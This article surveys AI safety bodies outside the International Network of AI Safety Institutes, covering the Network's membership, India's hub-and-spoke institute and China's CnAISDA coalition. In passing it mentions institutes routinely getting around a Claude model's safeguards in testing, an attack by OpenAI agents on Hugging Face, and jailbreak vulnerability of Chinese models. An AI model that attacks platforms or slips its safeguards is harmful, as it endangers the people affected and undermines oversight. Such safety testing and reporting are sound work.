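# National AI safety institutes that are not members of the International Network

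## How the Network was formed and who was left out, 2023 to 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) is a group of government bodies that work together on methods for testing advanced AI systems. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Since December 2025 its official name has been the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Some countries with their own AI safety bodies are not members. India announced an institute in January 2025, Chinese institutions formed a coalition with a similar purpose a month later, and Germany opened its institute in August 2026. All three came after the launch, and the Network has published no rules for admitting new members.

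### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI systems, usually without any power to regulate them. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to TIME, both wanted the technical capacity to judge for themselves how safe the newest models were. A government without that capacity depends heavily on what developers tell it. Some people already doubted private safety work because of companies' financial self-interest, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

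*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work centred on safety evaluations, in which staff give a model a range of tasks to see how it behaves and what it can do, for instance whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or misuse chemistry or biology. To test a model before its public release, an institute needs the developer's permission, known as pre-deployment access. In November 2024 the American and British institutes shared early results from a pre-deployment test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TIME reported that both institutes could routinely get around the model's safeguards.

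The institutes were small. CSIS put the typical budget in late 2024 at around $10 million a year, though the British institute had roughly £50 million, and put the staff of the more established institutes at 20 to 30 people. The EU's representative in the Network is the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that the office is not an AI safety institute because it has regulatory powers and a much broader remit.

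### From Seoul to San Francisco

The institutes first cooperated in pairs. The US and the UK, for example, signed a memorandum in April 2024. A larger group followed on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, where leaders from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They wanted their technical methods to be compatible, and said cooperation "may include" exchanging evaluations and data sets, sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitoring incidents. Only one sentence of the statement concerns the Network. In it, the signatories expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", but they did not define "key partners".

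Four months later the US Departments of Commerce and State called the first meeting. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the American institute, published the announcement, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). The two departments expected experts from "each member's AI safety institute, or equivalent government-backed scientific office" to attend. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners".

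By then, nine of the eleven Seoul signatories had become members, but Germany and Italy had not. Kenya, which had not signed, was the tenth and final member. CSIS dates its confirmation to the September announcement.

None of the governments involved seems to have explained the change in public. The lack of an institute does not seem to be enough to explain why Germany and Italy were left out. A CFG footnote lists both among the signatories that had announced no substantial plans, but it also lists Australia, Canada and South Korea, which all got seats. CSIS added that neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would set up an institute. The EU's seat does not seem to be enough of an explanation either. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) noted that Germany and Italy were taking part only through the EU, but France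 is also in the EU and has its own seat.

The two explanations account for the list of members better together than separately. France had a national evaluation programme, which the computer science institute Inria and the metrology laboratory LNE had announced in May. Germany and Italy had announced nothing comparable, and the EU could represent them, but no other member could represent Australia or Kenya. This is a guess that fits the list, and it doesn't explain why the last place went to Kenya rather than another country outside Europe.

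The launch took place on 20 and 21 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* (2024) names the United States as the first chair. The agenda covered AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models) and risk assessment. Governments and philanthropies pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the Network also attended. TIME called China's absence from the membership "notable".

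### What membership requires

In its mission statement of 21 November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as technical organisations and as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". The founders wrote this to describe themselves, not as a test for anyone else. As a condition of entry, it would be easy to meet. A government would only need to have given an office a mandate for AI safety and evaluation. The office would not need to be called an "institute" or to have a record of testing models, and it could be a regulator, as the EU AI Office is.

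The same statement includes inclusion as a fourth area of work, alongside research, testing and guidance. The members plan to share information and technical tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development, "where appropriate". This plan offers help to non-members but no way to join the Network.

No published document of the Network appears to set admission criteria, an application procedure or an observer status. There is nothing on these in the Seoul Statement, the mission statement or the public announcements about the Network from December 2025 to July 2026. The founders did leave room for growth. The American fact sheet for the launch uses the phrase "initial members", and the founders left governance and structure for the members to discuss in San Francisco. The members have not published any agreement from that meeting about new members. Shortly before it, Adan,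 Guest and Araujo wrote that the Network had no formal procedures for deciding eligibility and was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body in its own right. On the public record, that description still holds. CSIS thought that members by default made decisions by consensus or by opting in. If that is still so, a newcomer would presumably need all ten members to agree, or at least none to object.

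### Proposals for admitting others

Think tanks saw this gap in 2024 and tried to fill it. The most detailed plan came from Adan, Guest and Araujo, whose paper appeared with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They proposed three tiers:

| Tier | Who could join | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an established AISI or an equivalent body | Full vote, leadership of working groups, all shared resources | Take part in all activities, help run the Network |
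| Associate member | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Seats in working groups, some shared resources, no vote | Contribute to working groups, share information |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities, companies | Seats in particular projects, selected resources | Give expert advice, support public engagement |

One argument for enlarging the Network is that an autonomous cyberattack can hit any country, and some countries with AI development close to the frontier were outside the Network. More members would also make it less likely that countries write incompatible standards, and would bring money, staff and legitimacy. The argument against enlargement is that a larger Network could lose focus. New members might also know less about the subject or have weaker cybersecurity, which matters a great deal if core members can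 see everything the Network shares. Existing members might refuse to work with states they regard as rivals.

The associate tier was their answer to most of these worries. It would take in beginners, but it could also include a country that did serious AI safety work but that the core members wanted to keep at some distance for security or geopolitical reasons. Short projects would let members try out a new partner, and if the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project. They did not think every country should found an institute just to join, because that could waste resources. They suggested that regional institutes could represent several countries instead. They also conceded that a government might not like the formal rank it gets.

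CSIS preferred a single class of members with an entry test. Allen and Adamson thought the Network should be open to more countries, including developing ones, provided that applicants first showed a minimum of expertise and capacity. They argued that every extra member takes up the others' staff time, and that even a friendly country may have little to contribute technically. For countries that did not qualify, they suggested partnership programmes with the OECD, the G20 or the Global Partnership on AI. They also wanted a member's influence to depend on its contribution, which in practice meant leadership by the US and the UK. The entry test seems sensible, but it would hold later applicants to a standard that some founders might have struggled to meet. By CSIS's own account, two of the ten founding members had not yet committed to having an institute.

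A third group, The Future Society, wanted the members to agree in San Francisco on clear criteria and terms of membership. Its *Safer together* (2024) also proposed a secretariat that would handle admissions, among other tasks. It could rotate among the members, stay in one country or sit inside an organisation such as the UN or the OECD. The Network's published documents do not show that the members adopted an entry test, membership tiers or an admissions office.

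### What members get

The most tangible benefit of membership is a place in the joint testing exercises. The Network has published three, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third, which covered AI agents. In these systems, a language model plans a course of action, uses software tools and carries out tasks with little supervision. Every member except the United States took part in this exercise.

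Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and human annotators checked their judgments. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English annotations, and six members translated the material into their own languages. The agents passed about 40% of the time in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% for models in an earlier exercise built on ordinary conversation. The comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and data. The judge models disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient.

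The UK led the other half, on cybersecurity. The British, Australian and EU teams ran two models on the same two benchmarks with the same settings, and then each team varied something different. Doubling the text an agent could use, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The teams also found that faults in the test environment had affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may have understated what the models could do. The participants ran the exercise more to learn how to test agents than to measure these particular models.

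Institutes outside the Network can read the test results but have no say in how the tests are designed. The nine languages tested included Hindi and Telugu, although the Network has no Indian member. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that the automated judges were least reliable in Hindi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

Their study also shows that the members benefit unevenly. They coded each institute's role in all three exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. They found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the exercises. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, and Singapore ran them on its own platform. The study acknowledges that a report may leave out work that was done, and Canada may have preferred its role.

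Membership does not seem to bring early access to unreleased models. Adan, Guest and Araujo had advised against sharing such access across the Network, because the information is too sensitive and because the companies, like the British and American institutes, would probably rather keep to bilateral deals. A country that wants access has to negotiate with the developers itself, whether or not it is a member.

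Members also meet in person. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists nine of the ten members, all but Kenya, as attending a directors' meeting in July 2025.

### A new name and the same ten members

At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members changed the Network's name, removing the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) describes the new name as a sign of a sharper focus on the science of measurement. The UK became Network Coordinator, a role it holds through 2026.

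The American view of the Network's purpose is more political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence" as the aims of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US institute. Because the Network has no written membership criteria, the views of one large member could strongly affect an application.

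The latest membership list is from July 2026, when the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names the same ten members as at the launch, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues still counted ten in November 2026. Germany was not on the July list under its own name, although it had formally decided on 8 June to found an institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026).

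## India's institute from 2025

India took part in the diplomacy that led to the Network but has not become a member. It signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 it joined 26 other countries and the EU in a ministers' statement on AI safety. The Network grew out of the summit's separate leaders' statement, which India did not sign. In January 2025, two months after the Network's launch, the Indian government announced its own institute.

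### How the plan arose

The institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme to build up AI research and industry. The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. Six of its seven pillars cover computing power, data, Indian-built models, applications, training and finance for start-ups. The seventh, Safe and Trusted AI, gave supporters of an institute an existing programme that could house it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank with a branch in New Delhi, expected companies to back the idea because national testing capacity could help to avoid burdensome regulation and align Indian rules with those of foreign markets.

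In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Rudra Chaudhuri, then director of Carnegie India, reported that people in Indian government, industry and civil society were divided over whether to create an institute. Supporters wanted technical skills that the government lacked, and hoped that an Indian institute would encourage other developing countries to found their own. Sceptics feared one more bureaucracy in a crowded field, and some asked whether India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri traced much of the scepticism to a belief that foreign institutes were essentially rule-making bodies, which was not true of the first ones.

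His own proposal was for a centre at a leading technical university or a hub for social projects, with laboratories where researchers from countries such as Kenya or Germany could work with Indians on AI for farming, water or health. It did not need to be called an institute. The ministries would remain responsible for regulation.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which runs the mission, also held a consultation in 2024 on the institute's scope and how it would work. In December the opposition politician Derek O'Brien asked in the upper house of parliament whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would select its members. The minister of state, Jitin Prasada, answered neither question. His reply, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), is mostly a progress report on the seven pillars.

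Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, announced the institute six weeks later. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), it would do research on Indian data, suited to the country's social and linguistic diversity. Like Chaudhuri's plan, this one relies on existing universities and companies, but it does not include the shared laboratories for foreign researchers.

### The hub, the spokes and the money

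India's institute uses a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central office gives out projects to universities, companies and other partners. The hub is effectively the IndiaAI Mission, a division of the state-owned Digital India Corporation. The mission "incubates" the institute, and partners join by taking up projects under the Safe and Trusted pillar. The announcement did not specify staff, premises or a budget for the hub. China's counterpart also builds on existing institutions.

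The mission selects partners through open calls. It publishes a list of themes, and Indian universities, research bodies, start-ups and companies apply. The second call opened in December 2024 and covered watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. It drew more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office. A committee with members from several sectors evaluated the proposals, and the government announced five winners in October 2025.

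The first call had produced eight projects:

| Subject | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| Machine unlearning in generative models | IIT Jodhpur |
| Synthetic data to reduce bias | IIT Roorkee |
| Bias in health care systems | National Institute of Technology Raipur |
| Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Center |
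| Tools for assessing fairness | IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Center |
| ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for participatory audits | Civic Data Labs |
| Track-LLM, on transparency and risk assessment for language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Center |

MeitY's list does not give the size of the grants. The mission's total budget is a poor guide to their size, because it also pays for access to more than 38,000 graphics processors and support for thousands of students.

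The Jodhpur project, on machine unlearning, is a good example of the technical work. A language model can absorb private, copyrighted or dangerous material during training. Deleting that material from the data set later does not remove it from the model, and training a new model from scratch is expensive. In machine unlearning, researchers instead adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the material. The result is hard to check, because a cleverly worded request may still bring the material out, and the adjustment may damage abilities that the developer wanted to keep.

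A reliable method would interest any institute concerned about what models know about weapons or hacking. Most of the other first-round projects are about bias, fairness and privacy, and none of the eight titles mentions the tests for dangerous capabilities that were central to the first institutes. The second round is somewhat closer to security, and includes detectors for fake video and audio, one of them called Saakshya, and penetration testing tools, which attack generative AI systems to find weak points. AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen Safe and Trusted AI* also mentions public data sets for work on gender bias.

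### Who leads it

The institute does not appear to have a director. The government did not name one when it announced the institute or in its later accounts of it. Other parts of the mission do have directors. Inc42's *Bhashini CEO Amitabh Nag Gets Additional Charge As Director Of IndiaAI* reported that Nag had become director of both the data platform and the applications programme.

Responsibility therefore falls to the civil servants who run the mission. Abhishek Singh was its chief executive when Vaishnaw announced the institute. An order of 31 March 2026 moved him to the National Testing Agency, which runs entrance examinations, and the mission did not announce his successor until 5 June. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that Saurabh Vijay had taken over as chief executive and Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary at MeitY, as chief operating officer. The announcement still described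 Vijay as head of the authority that issues India's national identity numbers, so he may be doing both jobs.

Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the school of data science and AI at IIT Madras, is the most visible academic in this field. His known posts are all outside the institute, though he is sometimes close enough to its work to look like its head. He led the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines (LexisNexis, *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach*, 2025), chaired the Safe and Trusted AI working group for the New Delhi summit, and sits on the government's expert committee on AI policy.

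### Its place in the governance guidelines

Ravindran's committee gave the institute a much larger job than managing grants. Under MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the ministry released that November, India would rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, with three bodies at the centre:

- The AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across ministries, with the government's Principal Scientific Adviser in the chair.
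- The Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group on new capabilities, risks, gaps in regulation and diplomacy.
- The AI Safety Institute would test AI systems, draft standards and ways to measure compliance with them, train people, and supply both other bodies with risk assessments.

The institute would have no power to punish anyone. Sectoral regulators, such as the central bank in finance, would enforce the law, and the institute would help by explaining how existing law applies to AI. The committee also recommended a dedicated secretariat and "adequate resources" for the institute, which suggests that it had neither at the time.

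MeitY set up the first body in April 2026 under a longer name, the AI Governance and Economic Group. Its chair is Vaishnaw, not the Principal Scientific Adviser, and his deputy is Prasada, according to The Manufacturing Frontier's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*. AskFuzz's *India develops well calibrated AI law framework* lists S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, as chair of the expert committee. MeitY therefore leads both bodies the institute is supposed to advise, and it also runs the mission that contains the institute. This may speed up decisions, but MeitY's job under the guidelines includes promoting AI adoption, and an institute inside it may find it hard to give unwelcome advice.

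### An institute or a funding programme?

By October 2026 the institute's visible output was 13 projects, eight from the first call and five from the second. The government claims more for the institute, but in vague terms. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it in March as working to build safety and trust among universities, start-ups, industry and ministries. It listed only eight projects as under way and others, on the second call's themes, as still under evaluation, although the government had announced that call's winners five months earlier.

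Officials disagree on whether the institute exists yet. The guidelines call it "recently established". Three months later, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) listed it among the new institutions that the same guidelines recommended establishing. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported Shrivastava as saying in October 2026 that the mission would add projects once the institute was formally constituted. An opinion piece that month, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), treated India as still lacking one. These statements are easiest to reconcile if the institute is so far a name for a set of projects and not yet an organisation.

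The criticism that the institute is really a funding programme is hard to dismiss. The mission had chosen the first eight projects and opened the second call before Vaishnaw announced the institute. Judging from public documents, the same 13 teams could have received the same grants if he had never announced it. The institute would differ from a funding programme if it carried out the tasks in its guidelines, which are testing models, drafting standards and assessing risks for ministers. In its accounts of the institute, the government mentions no finished example of any of these.

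The complaints also come from the universities. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, which holds the unlearning grant, said at the same event as Shrivastava that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". In the government's defence, a hub-and-spoke body is supposed to work through grants, university research takes time, and the data sets on gender bias might one day meet part of Vatsa's complaint. But the institute would still need a hub whose staff can decide which tests matter, run them on new models and tell ministers what the results mean.

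The slow start also fits the government's priorities. In September 2026, ministry sources distinguished India's work on applications from foreign worries about frontier models, according to Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026). That distinction has become harder to maintain. Shrivastava cited Anthropic's Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as reasons for proper regulation. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on regulating AI within a month. It was still not out on 6 December, and MeitY blamed the delay on developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

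### Should India join the Network?

Ravindran's committee assumed that India would take part in forums such as the Network, and wanted the institute to "anchor" that participation and represent the country's views on scale, diversity and inclusion. Neither India nor the Network appears to have published an application, an invitation or a refusal.

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was an obvious occasion for India to announce a bid to join the Network. Delegations came from more than 80 countries, and it was the first summit in the series held in a developing country. Vinod Rai's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* describes a non-binding declaration on trustworthy AI and fair access to its benefits, and a shift of emphasis from frontier risks to development. Its account of the results includes new research partnerships on safety and cybersecurity but does not mention the institute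 or the Network. Before the summit, Indian organisers had promoted a different kind of cooperation. The Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025) describes plans to discuss an "AI Safety Commons" of shared data sets, benchmarks and governance resources for developing countries.

Since then, Indian officials have asked for a say in international AI governance without mentioning the International Network. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reported that Kirti Vardhan Singh, the minister of state for external affairs, called the UN the foremost place for building global consensus when he spoke in Geneva in July. He added that developing countries had to close gaps in capacity before they could take a meaningful part in governing AI. In October, Shrivastava objected to rules that the US and China might settle between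 themselves.

According to Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*, people at the 2024 consultation argued that India should join the network quickly, because it could speak for emerging economies and would otherwise miss its chance to shape international standards. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* also saw India as a possible bridge between rich and poor countries. The reasons for staying out are less explicit. A government that prefers the UN may not want to add legitimacy to a small group that others founded, and one that cares mostly about applications may see little use in joint work on frontier models. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) reports a related view from industry experts, who want rules distinct from the American and European ones because of problems such as deepfakes and cyberattacks.

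Wanting different rules is a weak reason to avoid shared testing, though, because the Network cannot impose rules on its members. Indian researchers could help most in Hindi and Telugu, where the Network's automated judges did especially badly. India's lack of a testing team is a more serious, practical obstacle. Without one, India would probably get a role like Kenya's in the third exercise, writing tasks for others to run, but even that would give it some say in how the Network tests models in Indian languages.

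## China's CnAISDA from 2025

China took part in the summits that led to the Network but was not a member of it. A vice minister of science and technology led its delegation to Bletchley Park in 2023, where China signed the declaration. Chinese representatives also attended the Seoul summit, but China did not sign the statement that announced plans for the Network. When the members met in San Francisco in November 2024, individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. China had no single body to send until three months later, when it presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

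### Why China had no institute in 2024

Several Chinese organisations wanted to become the national AI safety institute. Shanghai set up a local body in July 2024, and Beijing followed with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which shortened its name to Beijing-AISI and hosted the British institute for a meeting that October. *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, by Elmgren and Guest, describes this rivalry as one cause of the delay in creating a national institute. It also cites prestige, since China wanted to lead in AI governance and would have been embarrassed to copy a British and American model in order to join the International Network and then not be invited.

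China also faced pressure from abroad to set up an institute. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the China analyst Matt Sheehan reports that foreign contacts in AI policy told China it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Yet Kenya and Australia were admitted without one. Either the contacts were giving their own advice rather than stating a rule, or the organisers expected more of China than of other countries.

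### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA had little more than a sparse English-language website and an entry in the official list of side events for the Paris AI Action Summit when DigiChina described it on 6 February 2025. Its launch event took place in Paris on 11 February.

Some later texts give another founding date. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American research institute MIRI, incorrectly gives June 2025. The memo cites the most detailed study of the association, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which dates the launch to February. The Carnegie Endowment published that study on 16 June 2025, which may be where the wrong month came from.

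Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, chaired the launch. He called the association China's equivalent of an AISI and said it would represent China in talks with institutes elsewhere, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

The association's programme, set out in a document it shared at the event, gives the United Nations the central role in consultations on governance and calls on safety institutes to promote dialogue on common risks. It also calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, and for the ability to curb the spread of dangerous models. This last aim is hard to reconcile with the Chinese practice of releasing models with open weights, because anyone can download the weights and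 developers cannot then recall them. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, defended open release in a newspaper article the day after the launch. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

### A coalition of eight institutions

The association's Chinese name means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety first and uses "association" where the Chinese has "network". Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home, and perhaps also to avoid confusion with the International Network. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. Chinese regulators have often used it to refer to control of political content, so Chinese and foreign experts can mean different things when they agree on "AI safety".

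"Network" is the more accurate word, because CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions that keep their own staff and work. DigiChina found eight members on its website:

| Member | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | The contact address, many of the leading figures, policy research and safety benchmarks |
| Peking University | Research on alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems in line with human values |
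| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Safety evaluations, conferences and contacts with foreign scientists |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Large-scale testing, backed by experience of building its own models |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Evaluations, standards and voluntary commitments by companies |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Unclear, possibly administrative support or a voice for industry |
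| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research on AI ethics, governance and safety |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Help in organising the Paris launch |

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the strongest tester of the eight. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes its OpenCompass system, which runs language models through hundreds of benchmarks so that researchers can compare successive generations. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks, together with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Some of the tests used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software. All of this was the laboratory's work, not CnAISDA's.

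Unlike the other members, CCID has little connection with AI. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, as CAICT does. It coordinates industry bodies such as the China Semiconductor Industry Association and does some work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues think it may have been included to balance the members whose main concern is safety.

### Who leads it

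CnAISDA does not appear to have a single head. In February 2025 its website listed ten experts without giving their roles, and later accounts do not name a director. The best-known figures all work at Tsinghua:

- Fu Ying leads the university's Center for International Security and Strategy. She has been CnAISDA's main public advocate, although in June 2025 its website did not mention her.
- Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, leads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI would eliminate humans if they did nothing about it.
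- Xue Lan leads the Institute for AI International Governance, is dean of the Schwarzman Scholars master's programme and advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also helped build the association. He directs Beijing-AISI, which is not a member even though it appears to test Chinese models.

### Ties to the state

Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support but did not say which part of the government provided it. Singer and colleagues suspected that it came from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, which also coordinates AI policy across ministries. An NDRC official later publicly confirmed the government's backing, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Sheehan's contacts told him that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC, although the association is not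 formally part of the government.

The NDRC is a powerful sponsor, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the country's compulsory tests of AI models. It requires developers to register models and test them before release. For years these tests dealt mainly with political content, but the regulator has since begun to look at cyberattacks and loss of human control too. It relies on two technical bodies, the standards committee TC260 and the cybersecurity centre CNCERT, neither of which is a member of CnAISDA. The regulator, which can order tests, is therefore separate from CnAISDA, which discusses testing with foreign institutes.

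CnAISDA had no staff, research teams or budget of its own in 2025, when the British institute had more than 100 full-time employees. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* described it as a loose network without a secretariat or an executive body, and published accounts of its work in 2026 mention neither. Its members test models, though it does not do so itself. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that even one member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, can legally demand pre-deployment access to other companies' models. The laboratory also builds models, so it would be evaluating its competitors' models.

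### Its work up to late 2026

After Paris, CnAISDA's main venue was the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai every July. In 2025 it ran panels there with foreign experts on subjects such as how to verify international agreements technically and what could go wrong when many AI agents interact. It also released a revised version of the voluntary safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed in December 2024 through an industry alliance linked to CAICT. DeepSeek did not sign the new version, which put slightly more weight on frontier risks and international cooperation. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that had signed similar commitments at the Seoul summit had fulfilled them.

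The 2026 event was more technical. On 18 July CnAISDA held a closed-door evening on how to test frontier models and agree on safety standards, with more than 70 participants. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated evaluation and named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's own thinking. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for AI safety capability. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, reports that the guests included members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, all Network countries, but does not mention anyone from their safety institutes.

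These activities are meetings and statements. CnAISDA does not appear to have published a test result under its own name or run a joint exercise with a foreign institute. Paul Triolo, who co-wrote the 2026 conference report, thinks foreigners were wrong to ask where China's institute was, because China spreads the work across many specialised bodies. He seems right about where the expertise is, but a foreign institute that wants to discuss, say, tests for biological risks still has to work out which body to approach, and CnAISDA can do little more than make introductions.

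### Will a new organisation replace it?

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced China's support for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to be based in Shanghai. In September 2025 Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that WAICO would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

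WAICO has more political weight than CnAISDA ever had. President Xi Jinping presented it in his first keynote at the Shanghai conference, and the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. It also offers its members practical benefits. Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

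WAICO and CnAISDA do different work, though. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a Slovak institute for Asian studies, Veronika Blablová describes WAICO as mostly a container for AI projects that China already ran with individual countries, and says little is known about its funding or how it will function. WAICO would also be a strange delegate to a meeting of national institutes, since it has 37 member states and cannot speak for China alone. CnAISDA held its evening event two days after the signing, and the organisers' report still described CnAISDA as representing China.

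On this evidence, WAICO has taken over as China's main forum for AI diplomacy, while CnAISDA remains its contact point for foreign safety institutes. WAICO may still make CnAISDA less important indirectly, because China has less reason to seek a seat in the International Network, which the United States first chaired, when it hosts an international organisation of its own.

### The case for admitting China

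Neither China nor the Network appears to have published an application or invitation for China to join. DigiChina thought in 2025 that CnAISDA might make membership possible, but expected opposition to continue.

Supporters of admission start from the premise that China's models are among the most capable in the world, which is hard to dispute. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, cites the Kimi K3 model from the Chinese company Moonshot as evidence that Chinese systems can approach frontier quality at a fraction of Western prices. Without China, a network meant to study advanced AI is missing one of the two leading producers.

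They add that the risks cross borders, which is also a general argument for a larger Network. The point is stronger for open-weight models, because people in any country can run one released in China. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

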